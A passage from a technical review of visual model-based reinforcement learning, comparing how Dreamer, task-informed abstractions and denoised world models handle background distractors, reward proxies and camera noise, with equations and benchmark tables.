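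The damage from the coloured grids depended on their connection to the time and action. When Hutson and colleagues instead picked one of the same 2,500 grids at random at every step, DreamerV3 learned the task well, even though the grids were just as bright and covered as much of the image.

Part of the reason is the predictability term in Dreamer's loss, which penalises information that the model could not have predicted from memory. Identifying one of 2,500 equally likely grids takes ln 2,500, or about 7.8 nats, the unit in which the loss measures this information. When the grids appear in random order, a model that encodes the grid is penalised for that information at every step, because nothing in the past helps predict the next grid. In Reafferent Control, the penalty falls towards zero as the transition model learns which grid goes with each combination of time and action.

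A rough calculation shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the grid fills half the image and its colours are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A decoder that draws mid-grey everywhere has an average squared error of 1/12 on each of 6,144 numbers, or 512 per step in total. Removing most of that error reduces the loss by far more than 7.8 nats, so the loss favours encoding the grid in either order, provided the encoder can learn to recognise it.

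The larger difference is probably in the transition model. When the order is random, the model has nothing to learn about which grid comes next, so its capacity remains available for the cheetah. When time and action determine the grid, each of the 2,500 combinations it memorises reduces the loss. The cheetah's own movements are harder to predict, particularly around contact with the ground, so using the same capacity on them brings a smaller and less certain reduction. Hutson and colleagues give broadly this explanation, in which the model uses its capacity on what is easy to predict and neglects dynamics that are uncertain but more important.

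Unpredictable backgrounds can still do harm. In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) built NoisyShape, a test environment with no reward. The agent's actions change a shape's form, size and colour, while the shape's position and the video frame behind it are random at every step. The team trained small networks, called probes, to read these properties from DreamerV3's latent state. The probes recovered the random position almost exactly, although it was useless for predicting anything. DreamerV3 also lost track of the shape's form when it imagined 15 steps ahead without new images.

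So the encoder stores some noise, which can interfere with the imagined rollouts Dreamer uses to train its policy. In the same team's control tasks, the older methods also struggled when video frames were shown in random order. This doesn't directly conflict with the finding that DreamerV3 copes with randomly ordered coloured grids, because natural video frames differ from those grids in many ways and the experiments used different tasks. But the DreamerV3 finding doesn't extend to all random backgrounds.

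### Balancing the image and reward losses

If the image loss overwhelms the reward loss, an obvious remedy is to change their weights. Ma and colleagues had shown that multiplying the reward loss by 10 or 100 speeds up learning, but the best factor varied between tasks. HarmonyDream therefore learns the weights during training. For each of the three losses $\mathcal{L}_i$ (image, reward and predictability), it adds one adjustable number $\sigma_i$ and minimises

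$$\sum_i \left[\frac{\mathcal{L}_i}{\sigma_i} + \ln(1+\sigma_i)\right].$$

A larger $\sigma_i$ shrinks the corresponding weighted loss but increases the second term, so each $\sigma_i$ settles at a value that depends on the average size of its loss. If the image loss averages 100 and the reward loss averages 1, their weights settle at about 0.01 and 0.62. The weighted losses are then 0.99 and 0.62, so the image loss no longer dominates. With $\ln \sigma_i$ in place of $\ln(1+\sigma_i)$, every weighted loss would equal exactly 1, but a very small reward loss would then get a very large weight, which could make training unstable.

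Ma and colleagues tried this on a version of the control suite that changes seven visual factors at the start of each episode, including the floor, the lighting and the robot's colour. HarmonyDream learned much faster than DreamerV2. On Cheetah Run, DreamerV2's predictability loss diverged during training, while HarmonyDream's converged. With natural-video backgrounds, HarmonyDream also learned faster than a denoised world model and RePo, which does not reconstruct images.

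Some of the largest gains came on tasks without any added distractor. In two robot-arm tasks, HarmonyDream succeeded in over 75% of attempts at pushing an object and over 90% at assembling parts, while DreamerV2 learned nothing useful. The objects that matter in these tasks are small, and a model can neglect them in favor of the rest of the image even when the rest is just a motionless table.

DreamerV3, which appeared while this work was under way, only partly corrects the imbalance between the reward and image losses. It uses a different form of reward loss that gives larger values, but Ma and colleagues still found the reward loss about 100 times smaller than the image loss on a visually demanding set of robot tasks. Adding their loss weights to DreamerV3 improved its results on robot-arm tasks and in Minecraft.

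Later work also uses reward to decide which parts of the image the model should reconstruct. StarWM has an attention module that selects regions of the image for the latent state, and a separate stream handles the rest. The default version of the module learns from two signals, one that favours regions the agent's actions change and one that favours regions that stay consistent over time. On the Reacher task, where an arm must touch a stationary target, the default version scored 690 with video frames in random order but only 391 with ordinary video. Ordinary video is also consistent over time, so the module selected it instead of the target. When Zhang and colleagues trained the module to predict reward as well, the score with ordinary video rose to 789.

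Strengthening the reward signal helps against distractors because they don't predict reward. It gives no such protection against a proxy like the lamp.

### Background in the latent state without a low score

A recent probe of DreamerV3's latent space complicates the rule suggested by the results so far, that a latent state full of background leads to poor control. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two simulated robot-arm tasks from the Realistic ManiSkill benchmark, lifting a cube and turning a faucet. For each episode, the benchmark randomly chooses one of 88 scanned indoor scenes as the background.

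For each of six training runs, the team encoded 5,000 frames from 50 episodes and found each frame's five nearest neighbours in the latent space, excluding frames from the same episode. If the latent state ignored the background, about 1 in 88 neighbours, or 1.1%, would share the frame's scene. With DreamerV3, 41% did on both tasks. The team's own method, VIBES, trains the latent state to predict rewards and its own next value instead of pixels. With VIBES, 8% of neighbours shared the frame's scene on the cube task and 6% on the faucet task.

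DreamerV3 nevertheless had the highest average score on both.

| Method | Learned parameters (millions) | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, larger version | 10.5 | 607 | 851 |
| VIBES | 3.3 | 562 | 757 |
| DreamerV3, smaller version | 0.7 | 435 | 105 |
| HRSSM | 11.0 | 284 | 278 |
| Task-informed abstractions | 13.8 | 274 | 47 |
| Denoised world model | 7.5 | 155 | 71 |
| RePo | 1.7 | 83 | 92 |

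The differences between the larger DreamerV3 and VIBES could be due to chance. HRSSM, which hides parts of the image during training and groups situations by their rewards and outcomes, did much worse than both, as did the other specialised methods. However, the results for task-informed abstractions on the cube task varied so much over three runs that we can conclude little from them.

Freed and colleagues copied the scores of the last four methods from an earlier paper and ran the others themselves. Their DreamerV3 agents also had about 203,000 interactions with the environment, compared with 100,000 for VIBES. These differences weaken the ranking, but they don't change the main observation that an agent whose latent space was strongly organised by background learned both tasks well.

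The nearest-neighbour probe measures how the latent space is arranged, not which parts of it the agent uses. A latent state can record the room and the exact position of the cube in separate dimensions. Two frames from the same room then tend to be close together, but the actor and the reward head can still rely on the dimensions for the cube. In the worked example with a linear reward head, a feature unrelated to reward gets no weight, however prominent it is. Background information does harm when it displaces or blurs the information the agent needs, and a nearest-neighbour count can't show whether that has happened.

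The small DreamerV3's result fits this account. It has about a fifteenth of the larger version's parameters, and it scored 105 on the faucet task, while the larger version scored 851. This resembles the model-size experiment on Cheetah Run, but Freed and colleagues didn't report results for the same agents with plain backgrounds, so the small model may be too small to learn to turn a faucet even without distractors.

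The scenes in Realistic ManiSkill are also easy for a world model to predict, because they stay the same throughout an episode. Once the model has encoded the room, it only has to carry that information forward. By contrast, the Reafferent background changes at every step, and predicting it requires a table of 2,500 entries. Both are fully predictable, so the harm a background does seems to depend more on how much the model has to learn to predict it than on whether it can be predicted.

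Moving distractions did hurt the same version of DreamerV3. When Freed and colleagues ran it on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite in the dynamic setting, it averaged 277, while VIBES averaged 701. To isolate the effect of reconstruction, they then added a pixel-reconstruction objective to VIBES. Its average fell to 417, but its score on Cheetah Run, one of the standard tasks, fell only from 489 to 469. The researchers leave the reason for this difference as an open question.

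### Inability or a wrong goal

A low score shows that an agent isn't achieving the intended goal, but not why. The plain-background Dreamer that scored 21 on new videos earned an average reward of 0.021 per step, which corresponds to a speed of about 0.2 metres per second. A cheetah that sprinted backwards would also score close to zero. The score alone therefore can't distinguish a capability failure from goal misgeneralisation.

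Most of that evidence points to a capability failure. Dreamer's score is already low during training with background videos. It can't have learned to rely on a background feature that later stopped predicting reward, because the benchmark chooses the videos without regard to how the robot is doing. Replacing the driving videos with dog-walking videos also barely changes its score, which goes from 326 to 313 on Cheetah Run. The score should have dropped more if the agent had come to value something in the driving videos. The blurred legs and missing outlines suggest the simpler explanation that the model doesn't represent the robot well enough for the agent to control it.

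The agent that trained on a plain background fell from 876 to 21 when tested with a moving one. Its encoder had never processed a moving background, so it was probably producing latent states that the actor had not been trained on. This failure looks more like goal misgeneralisation, since the agent was competent in training, but Fu and colleagues report no sign that it competently pursued anything else in the new setting.

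The agent's behavior around decoy blocks is easy to misread in the same way. An agent that mistakes a yellow block for the blue one may act as if yellow were its target. If its latent state doesn't distinguish the two blocks, this is an error of perception. The behavior would be evidence of a wrong goal only if the agent could tell the blocks apart and still preferred the yellow one.

A more direct test is to compare the reward head's predictions with the actual rewards while the agent is failing. High predictions would mean that the learned reward is wrong, while accurate ones would mean that the agent lacks the ability to do better. In the lever task, DreamerV2's learned reward was wrong even without a distracting background, because the misleading feature was the robot's own arm.

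## Task-informed abstractions, which separate features by reward

Dreamer needs the image loss to learn useful visual features, but the same loss fills its latent state with background details. Task-informed abstractions (TIA), a method from Fu and colleagues, keeps the image loss and adds a second latent model for the background. TIA trains the two models to reconstruct the image together and uses the reward to determine which features each one represents.

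Fu and colleagues chose this design because reconstruction seemed to capture too much and reward prediction too little. An inverse model, which infers the action from two successive states, easily captures a robot arm but may miss the object the arm pushes. They also tested a version of Dreamer with an inverse model in place of the decoder, and TIA outperformed it.

### How two models share one image

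When the cheetah runs in front of a driving video, the task model encodes the scene as a latent state $s_t^+$ and the distractor model encodes it as $s_t^-$. Both models are complete recurrent state-space models that receive the images and the agent's actions.

1. Each model's decoder draws a full picture, $\hat x_t^+$ or $\hat x_t^-$.
2. A small layer combines extra outputs from both decoders into a mask $M_t$, which has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel.
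3. The mask blends the pictures into one reconstruction, $\hat x_t = M_t \odot \hat x_t^+ + (1-M_t)\odot \hat x_t^-$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.
4. A reward head predicts the reward from $s_t^+$.
5. A second reward head, the adversary, tries to predict the reward from $s_t^-$. The distractor model learns to make this prediction fail.

If the split works, the mask is close to 1 on the cheetah and close to 0 on the road behind it. The actor and critic use only $s_t^+$, and imagined rollouts run only in the task model, so a background that ends up in $s_t^-$ can't affect the policy.

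### The two objectives

The task model maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{task}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \Big[\ln q(x_t \mid s_t^+, s_t^-) + \ln q(r_t \mid s_t^+) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t^+\Big]$$

and the distractor model maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{distractor}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \Big[\ln q(x_t \mid s_t^+, s_t^-) + \lambda_O \ln q(x_t \mid s_t^-) - \lambda_R \max_q \ln q(r_t \mid s_t^-) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t^-\Big].$$

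The task objective is the same as Dreamer's, except that the image term depends on both models' states. The two models share this term, so either one can reconstruct any part of the image. Each model also has its own KL term, which is the predictability penalty from Dreamer.

The distractor objective has two further terms. The $\lambda_O$ term encourages the distractor model to reconstruct the whole image by itself, using an extra decoder. The $\lambda_R$ term penalises the distractor model when the adversary predicts the reward well. The adversary trains for several steps for each step of the distractor model, which keeps the adversary close to the best available predictor.

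The size of this penalty has a simple form, although Fu and colleagues don't write it this way. The adversary's loss is half the squared error plus a constant, so its best prediction is the average reward given $s_t^-$. Leaving out terms that don't depend on what the distractor model stores, the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda_R}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid s_t^-]\big).$$

It is zero when the average reward is the same for every distractor state, and it grows as the distractor state becomes more predictive of the reward.

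### Four assumptions

TIA assumes that the world has the following structure.

- **Image.** The two states together determine the image, $x_t = f(s_t^+, s_t^-)$.
- **Reward.** The reward depends only on the task state.
- **Zero mutual information.** The distractor state reveals nothing about the reward, $\mathrm{MI}(r_t; s_t^-) = 0$.
- **Separate dynamics.** Each state evolves without influence from the other, $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) = p(s_{t+1}^+\mid s_t^+,a_t)\,p(s_{t+1}^-\mid s_t^-,a_t)$.

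The last assumption would fail in ManyWorld if a decoy block could push the target block, but the team turned collisions off. They argue that TIA relaxes the assumption in practice, because a decoy that only covers the target can stay in the distractor model, while one that collides with it would affect the task and so move to the task model.

The adversary enforces the mutual-information assumption only approximately. It predicts only the average reward, so a distractor state could still contain other information about the reward, such as how much it varies.

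### Two ways the split can collapse

In one failure, the distractor model reconstructs the whole image by itself. The task model then no longer represents the robot, and the policy acts more or less at random. This failure can sustain itself, because random behaviour produces little useful reward and the adversary works only when rewards are informative.

The maximum penalty depends heavily on how much the reward varies. With $\lambda_R$ = 20,000, the value used for Cheetah Run, and a reward with a standard deviation of 0.2, the penalty can reach 400. Early in training, when the cheetah hardly moves, the reward might have a standard deviation of only 0.01. The penalty then can't exceed 1, which is negligible next to the image loss.

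In the opposite failure, the distractor model captures nothing and the task model reconstructs the whole image. TIA then reduces to Dreamer with a smaller model. Neither the shared image term nor the adversarial term prevents this, since an empty distractor state contains no information about reward. The $\lambda_O$ term is meant to penalize an empty distractor state.

The two weights therefore have to balance. Raising $\lambda_R$ or lowering $\lambda_O$ keeps the distractor model from capturing the whole image, and raising $\lambda_O$ keeps it from capturing nothing. Fu and colleagues suggest starting with a large $\lambda_R$ and increasing $\lambda_O$ slowly. They set $\lambda_R$ so that the adversarial term roughly matched the image loss. On the control tasks, this gave a $\lambda_R$ of 20,000 to 30,000, while $\lambda_O$ ranged from 0.25 for Walker to 2.5 for Finger Spin. Having to choose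 these weights for each task is a practical weakness, especially if nobody knows in advance how much of the image is background.

### Results on blocks, videos and Atari games

Fu and colleagues ran TIA and Dreamer with five seeds each on ManyWorld and the control tasks. With two decoys in ManyWorld, TIA scored modestly higher than Dreamer and was much more consistent, with a standard deviation across runs of 1.8 compared with 29.3. The team then tested the agents with three decoys and no further training. Among agents trained with two decoys, TIA scored 233 and Dreamer scored 192. Among those trained with one decoy, TIA scored 186 and Dreamer scored 198, so a split that works for one decoy doesn't necessarily work for three.

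On the control tasks, the team matched the models' total parameter counts at about 10 million. They trained with driving videos or white noise and tested with unseen videos of people walking dogs.

| Task | Dreamer, driving videos | TIA, driving videos | TIA, driving then dog videos | TIA, noise | TIA, noise then dog videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 184 | 596 | 629 | 745 | 355 |
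| Walker Run | 520 | 625 | 645 | 697 | 346 |
| Cheetah Run | 326 | 557 | 557 | 734 | 310 |

TIA scored higher than Dreamer on all three tasks with driving videos, but the runs varied widely. A two-tailed test gave p = 0.014 for the Hopper, 0.052 for the Walker and 0.061 for the Cheetah, so only the Hopper result is significant at the usual 5% level. Much of the variation came from the large pool of videos. When the team used 16 videos on Cheetah Run, the variation shrank and TIA's lead became clear.

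TIA narrowed the performance gap between plain and video backgrounds on five of ten control tasks. Walker Stand and Walker Walk had little gap to close, and Cartpole Swingup and Cup Catch remained difficult even with TIA.

TIA agents trained on driving videos kept their scores when tested on dog videos. Dreamer also kept its scores, though they were lower. When TIA was trained on noise and then tested on video, its scores fell by more than half on all three tasks. These noise-trained agents did no better than Dreamer before or after the switch, except possibly on Cheetah Run after the switch, where the runs varied too much to tell. TIA learns what to ignore only during training, and has no mechanism for rejecting an unfamiliar kind of background afterwards.

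In these tasks, researchers had added the distractors by hand. Fu and colleagues therefore also tried six Atari games, which already contain plenty of irrelevant detail. They chose games where model-based agents did much worse than model-free agents or people, and used one pair of weights for all six. TIA clearly beat DreamerV2 on Demon Attack, Robotank and Yars' Revenge. After 100 million steps, it matched or outperformed two model-free agents that had trained for 200 million. However, TIA's task model was as large as DreamerV2, at 20 million parameters, and its distractor model added another 12 million. The Atari comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the split as well as the control tasks do.

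### Can the reward still be read from the distractor state?

To check whether the adversarial term worked, Fu and colleagues compared three reward predictors during training. One used the task state, one used the distractor state, and one always predicted the average of all past rewards, regardless of the image. The task predictor's loss stayed slightly above 0.92, the lowest possible value for this type of loss. The distractor predictor's loss closely matched the loss from always predicting the average, so the team concluded that the distractor features were independent of the reward.

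That conclusion is a little too strong. The predictor that failed on the distractor state was the adversary, which the distractor model had been trained to make fail. A new predictor, trained after the distractor model was frozen, might still find some reward information in that state. The check does show that training achieved its objective and that the task state contained enough information to predict the reward.

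### Camera shake, a noisy sensor and a reaching arm

Wang and colleagues, who developed the denoised world model as an alternative, tested TIA on a wider range of disturbances. They ran each setting five times on Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Reacher Easy, and averaged the scores across the three tasks.

| Setting | Dreamer | TIA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain background | 849 | 770 |
| Video | 228 | 407 |
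| Video and noisy reward sensor | 212 | 261 |
| Video and camera shake | 99 | 152 |

TIA stayed ahead of Dreamer in every setting with a video, but most of its advantage disappeared when the team added another disturbance.

The mask can't keep camera shake out of the task model. It can assign some pixels to the robot and others to the background, but a shaking camera moves both, so the task model also has to represent the camera's movement to reconstruct the robot in the right place.

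With the noisy sensor, the background patch that alters the sensor reading affects the reward, so by TIA's assumptions it belongs in the task state. But Wang and colleagues report on their project page that TIA failed to identify any noise in this setting, so it did not separate out even the rest of the video.

On Reacher Easy with a video background, TIA's distractor model captured the robot's position and its task model captured the background, the reverse of the intended split. The agent earns reward by moving an arm to a randomly placed target, and the adversarial term doesn't stop the distractor model from representing the arm. A simplified version of the task suggests why. Suppose the arm and the target can each be on the left or the right, independently and with equal probability, and the agent gets a reward when they are on the same side. Neither position alone predicts the reward,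 but together they determine it. The distractor model can therefore store the arm's position without any penalty. A trained agent's arm usually follows the target, but its position alone can still be a poor predictor of the reward.

The arm in Reacher is essential to the task but nearly uncorrelated with reward when considered alone, so a relevant feature does not always correlate with reward. Fu and colleagues had reported a gain on Reacher Easy, so the failure on Reacher may depend on details of the setup.

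TIA also proved unstable. Wang and colleagues saw some runs collapse suddenly, often just as the adversarial loss spiked, and the distractor state then went unused. In the StarWM paper, Zhang and colleagues explain that the outcome of methods of this kind depends on a delicate balance between two objectives. Reconstruction pushes the encoder to preserve everything, while the other objective pushes particular content into particular parts of the latent state.

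### A second robot in the background

*AD3* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tested TIA in scenes with a distractor that looks like the agent, a recording of a second robot that the agent couldn't control. Each setting used four seeds.

| Task | Dreamer, driving videos | TIA, driving videos | Dreamer, second robot | TIA, second robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 151 | 432 | 540 | 474 |
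| Walker Run | 205 | 293 | 330 | 264 |
| Finger Spin | 191 | 123 | 448 | 352 |
| Hopper Hop | 0 | 50 | 92 | 51 |

TIA beat Dreamer on three of the four video tasks but trailed it on all four tasks with a second robot. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, though their direction is consistent.

The likely cause is the $\lambda_O$ term, which trains the distractor model to reconstruct the whole image. This is fairly harmless when most of the image is background. But when the two robots take up similar areas, the distractor model can reduce its reconstruction loss as much by drawing the agent as by drawing the other robot, and the models may swap roles.

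Giving the agent's actions to the distractor model makes such a swap easier. Wang, Wan and colleagues trained a pair of models without TIA's two extra terms and varied the actions that the distractor model received. The models swapped roles when it received the agent's actions, but they separated the robots well when it received the second robot's true actions. An agent wouldn't normally know the second robot's actions, so the team's own method estimates them from the images.

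### A proxy moves into the task state

TIA's central premise is that a feature correlated with reward is relevant to the task. A proxy violates this premise because it correlates with reward without being relevant, which is the opposite of the problem in Reacher.

The lamp that tracks the cheetah's speed is part of the image, so the shared image term encourages at least one model to reconstruct it. If the distractor model stores the lamp's brightness, the adversary can use it to predict the reward, and the distractor model is penalised. The task model has no such penalty, and storing the brightness may even improve its reward predictions. Training therefore tends to move this information out of the distractor state and into the task state, where the reward head, the critic and the actor can all use it.

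This is an inference from the objective. Fu and colleagues tested TIA on block and video distractors, so their results don't show what happens to a proxy. The closest evidence comes from the noisy sensor test, where TIA failed to set aside a video containing a patch that predicted reward. That patch changed the reward, whereas the lamp only accompanies it, but the adversarial term treats the two alike because it depends only on how well the distractor state predicts the reward.

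A rough calculation shows how strong the push could be. Take the Cheetah Run weights, $\lambda_R$ = 20,000 and $\lambda_O$ = 1.5, and a reward with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the lamp's brightness has a linear relationship with the reward and a correlation of $c$, storing it costs the distractor model about $400c^2$. At $c = 0.9$ the cost is 324. Suppose the lamp fills a ten-by-ten patch that the distractor model would otherwise draw wrong by 0.1 in every colour channel. Storing the brightness then improves its own reconstruction term by only 2.25. The lamp would be worth storing only if its correlation with reward were below about 0.08. (This leaves out the shared image term, which the task model can satisfy, and the predictability penalty.)

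A larger proxy could behave differently. If the whole video background tracked the reward and the drawing error stayed the same, the gain would be about 77, and the background would be worth storing up to a correlation of about 0.44. The distractor model could also keep only the part of a proxy that is unrelated to reward, such as a random flicker in the lamp. But TIA has no term that removes the reward-predicting part from the task state, so it can't be relied on to remove a proxy that correlates with reward throughout training.

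The reward head may not use the lamp even when it is in the task state. As in the earlier linear example, this depends on how well the latent state encodes speed. TIA may improve that encoding by removing the video from the task state, but it doesn't determine which feature the reward head uses when the lamp and speed predict the training rewards equally well. The same ambiguity affects reward models that learn from human preferences. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes comparisons in which an object's size and colour are perfectly correlated, so a model can reach zero training error by using colour even though the person cares about size.

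Fu and colleagues compare TIA to debiasing methods from supervised learning, which also train two models but treat a proxy in the opposite way. In debiasing, one model is biased by design, for instance because it is given only a known shortcut, and the main model learns to be independent of it. The shortcut ends up in the discarded model even though it predicts the answer, whereas TIA keeps features out of its discarded model if they predict the reward. Debiasing can remove a proxy because someone has already identified it. The spurious features were also already identified in a CartPole experiment in the survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where the robust policy receives four causal features and none of the eight spurious ones.

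CausalDreamer restricts where reward information is stored less strictly than TIA does. Jha and colleagues note that their objective encourages this information to enter the reward-relevant groups but doesn't penalise it in the others, so a lamp could be represented in both kinds of group. TIA's adversary is better at preventing the loss of information that helps predict reward, but for the same reason it is more likely to concentrate a proxy in the part that the policy uses.

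Passive observation may not be enough to determine which features matter. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, show that a distractor can share more information with an agent's actions than a feature the actions really affect, if a hidden cause drives both the distractor and the actions. They tested model-free agents that receive lists of numbers instead of images. Some of the added numbers drifted as the episode progressed and so correlated with reward. Their method randomises the agent's actions and keeps only the inputs whose behaviour changes. On the hardest version of Cheetah Run, agents averaged 436 over five seeds with this selection, 63 with all the inputs, and 33 with inputs selected by passive correlation with the actions.

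Randomising the agent's actions can reveal a proxy that depends only on elapsed time, because the proxy changes in the same way whatever the agent does. This test would not reveal the lamp as a proxy, because random actions stop the cheetah from running fast, which dims the lamp.

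## Denoised world models, which separate features by control

A denoised world model discards features that change on their own, whatever the agent does, whereas TIA discards features that don't predict reward. Wang and colleagues designed it to handle more kinds of disturbance than TIA can, including camera shake and a noisy reward sensor. It limits which parts of the latent state can influence each other and penalises information more heavily in the part that the policy uses, without needing an adversary.

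### Three parts and two reward heads

The full version divides the latent state into a kept part $k_t$, an independent part $n_t$ and a side-effect part $e_t$. Each has its own transition model:

$$p(k_t \mid k_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad p(n_t \mid n_{t-1}), \qquad p(e_t \mid k_t, n_t, e_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

The kept part $k_t$ responds to the agent's actions, while the independent part $n_t$ depends only on its own past. The side-effect part $e_t$ can depend on everything else, but nothing else depends on it. In the sunlit room example, the curtain belongs in $k_t$, the weather and the plane in $n_t$, and the bird in $e_t$.

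The model predicts reward as the sum of two reward heads, $\hat r_t = r^k(k_t) + r^n(n_t)$. The environment supplies only the total reward, so the model learns during training how to divide it. The policy trains only on $k_t$ and $r^k$.

A single decoder draws the image from all the parts. Unlike TIA's mask, it can handle a shaking camera, because it can combine the robot's posture from $k_t$ with the camera's position from $n_t$ to draw the robot in the right place.

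Wang and colleagues left the side-effect part out of their main experiments because the full version took longer to train and sometimes scored lower. Without that part, the bird has to go into $k_t$, since it responds to the agent. The results below therefore come from a version that separates features by control alone and keeps everything the agent can change in the state that the policy uses.

### Why the agent can ignore an additive influence

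As noted earlier, the model can safely discard the weather if it only adds to the reward and doesn't influence the kept part. The expected total reward then splits into two sums:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^k(k_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^n(n_t)\Big].$$

The second sum is the same for every policy, because $n_t$ evolves on its own. A policy that maximises the first sum therefore also maximises the total. The agent can choose its actions from $k_t$ alone, since $n_t$ doesn't help predict $k_{t+1}$.

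A traffic light is uncontrollable too, but its effect isn't additive. Suppose a driver receives these rewards:

| | Light is green | Light is red |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | 1 | −10 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

Driving gives a reward 1 higher than waiting when the light is green and 10 lower when it is red. If the reward were the sum of a term for the car and a term for the light, this difference would be the same for both colours. The model can therefore predict the reward accurately only if it puts the light in $k_t$, where one reward head has access to both the light and the car.

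Wind violates the other condition because it changes how a sailing boat moves. A transition model predicts the boat's motion poorly without the wind, so the wind also belongs in $k_t$. The kept part should hold whatever the agent controls and whatever interacts with it.

This works only if the model fits the data well. The reward loss is small compared with the image loss, so a model could get a small traffic light wrong with little effect on its total loss.

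### A higher price for information in the kept part

The factored structure alone doesn't remove anything, because $k_t$ could contain the whole scene and still satisfy it. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the fit in which $k_t$ holds the least information about the images. They measure that information as $I(k; x \mid a)$, the mutual information between the kept part and the images given the actions, and turn it into a loss as follows.

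1. For a given sequence of actions, take the distribution of $k$ after seeing the images and its distribution before seeing them. The average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two is the mutual information.
2. Replacing the "before" distribution with any other can only increase this average. The mutual information is therefore the minimum over all possible replacements.
3. Use the encoder for the "after" distribution and the transition model for the "before" distribution. The quantity to minimise is then the predictability term that Dreamer's loss already contains, applied to $k_t$.

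A penalty of strength $w$ on the mutual information therefore just increases the weight of an existing term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + (1+w)\,\mathrm{KL}_k + \mathrm{KL}_n + \mathrm{KL}_e.$$

In practice, Wang and colleagues write the last three terms as $\alpha(\mathrm{KL}_k + \rho\,\mathrm{KL}_n + \rho\,\mathrm{KL}_e)$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1, because this form trains more stably. Setting $\rho = 1$ removes the extra penalty.

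In the robot-arm experiment, $\alpha$ was 2 and $\rho$ was 0.125, so information was penalized eight times as heavily in $k_t$ as in $n_t$. Actions don't help to predict a background video, so the model can predict the video equally well in either part, and storing it in $n_t$ incurs a smaller penalty. Actions do help to predict the robot's posture, which favors keeping the robot in $k_t$.

If $\rho$ is too small, the model could store the robot's posture in $n_t$, where the policy can't access it. For example, if the next posture is five times as surprising without the actions as with them, but information in $n_t$ is penalized at one-eighth the rate, storing the posture there still incurs a smaller penalty. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by exempting the first 3 nats per step in $k_t$ from the penalty. They also found that weaker penalties often worked better on clean images.

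### Turning a television green

RoboDesk is a simulated desk with a robot arm. Wang and colleagues added a large television that plays natural videos and a green button on the desk that tints the picture green. The agent earns reward for moving the arm close to the button, for pressing it, and for how green the screen is. The videos also contain green, so a shot of a forest can raise the reward even if the agent does nothing. The room's lighting flickers, the camera shakes, the button's sensor drifts, and the desk holds loose blocks irrelevant to the task.

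The team decoded each part of the latent state separately to see what it contained. Dreamer's latent state captured everything, and TIA failed to separate out any of the noise. In the denoised world model, the kept part encoded the arm, the button, a small light on the desk and the green tint of the television screen. The discarded part encoded the camera, the room's lighting and the content of the videos. The model thus separated the tint, which the agent could change, from the videos, which it couldn't, although both occupy the same pixels.

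The denoised world model also generally earned the most reward. In another test, the team trained each encoder to predict the positions of the arm's joints from images. The denoised encoder had the lowest final error across a wide range of training-set sizes, so the model had kept information about the arm while removing the videos.

### Results on the control suite

The table below adds the denoised world model and CURL to the earlier comparison of Dreamer and TIA on three control tasks. CURL is a model-free agent that learns by matching different random crops of the same image.

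| Setting | Dreamer | TIA | Denoised world model | CURL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain background | 849 | 770 | 801 | 417 |
| Video | 228 | 407 | 598 | 478 |
| Video and noisy reward sensor | 212 | 261 | 563 | 354 |
| Video and camera shake | 99 | 152 | 254 | 390 |

The noisy sensor barely lowered the denoised model's score. The background patch changes the reward roughly additively, so the second reward head can account for it. Camera shake remained difficult, and CURL handled it best, probably because random cropping resembles a shifting camera.

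The denoised model's lead over TIA varied by task, according to the scores in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* by Liu, Huang and colleagues. With video alone, the denoised model scored 544 on Reacher and TIA scored 123, because TIA had put the robot in the wrong part. The gaps were much smaller on Cheetah Run (431 against 388) and Walker Walk (790 against 685). With the noisy sensor, the denoised model led by more than 170 points on every task.

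The denoised model's lead also depends on how the policy learns. The table's scores for the three world models come from policies trained by passing gradients through imagined rollouts. When Wang and colleagues used soft actor-critic instead, the denoised model scored 310 with video and TIA scored 318. The denoised model still led with the noisy sensor and with camera shake, but by smaller margins.

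All these distractors evolve independently of the agent. In the Reafferent Control test, where the background partly depended on the agent's last action, the denoised world model failed almost completely.

### Reacher's randomly placed target

In Reacher, the agent can't move the target but needs to know where it is, so the model should keep the target's position in $k_t$. In the previous section's simplified version, the agent earns a reward of 1 when the arm and the target are on the same side. If $k_t$ holds only the arm's position and $n_t$ holds only the target's, the best sum of two separate reward predictions is 0.5 in every case. The model can predict the reward perfectly if $k_t$ holds both positions.

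The model also needs little information to keep track of the target, because the target stays still during an episode. Once the model has encoded its position, later images add nothing new about it. The score of 544 with video backgrounds suggests that the policy often had access to the target.

It may not have been reliable, though. On clean images, the denoised model matched or beat Dreamer on Cheetah and nearly matched it on Walker, but on Reacher it scored 686 against Dreamer's 876. This could be because the target sometimes ended up in the discarded part. But the denoised model's Reacher scores had a standard deviation of 216, so the gap could also be partly due to chance.

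### Proxies the agent can change

The lamp that brightens when the cheetah runs fast depends on the agent's actions, but only through the cheetah's speed. Without a side-effect part, the model has to put the lamp in $k_t$, because $n_t$ can't depend on the agent's actions. The full version could move it to $e_t$, but the training objective does little to encourage this. If the brightness follows exactly from the speed and $k_t$ already encodes the speed, storing the brightness there adds no information and no penalty. If $k_t$ encodes the speed poorly, the reward loss favours adding the brightness to $k_t$.

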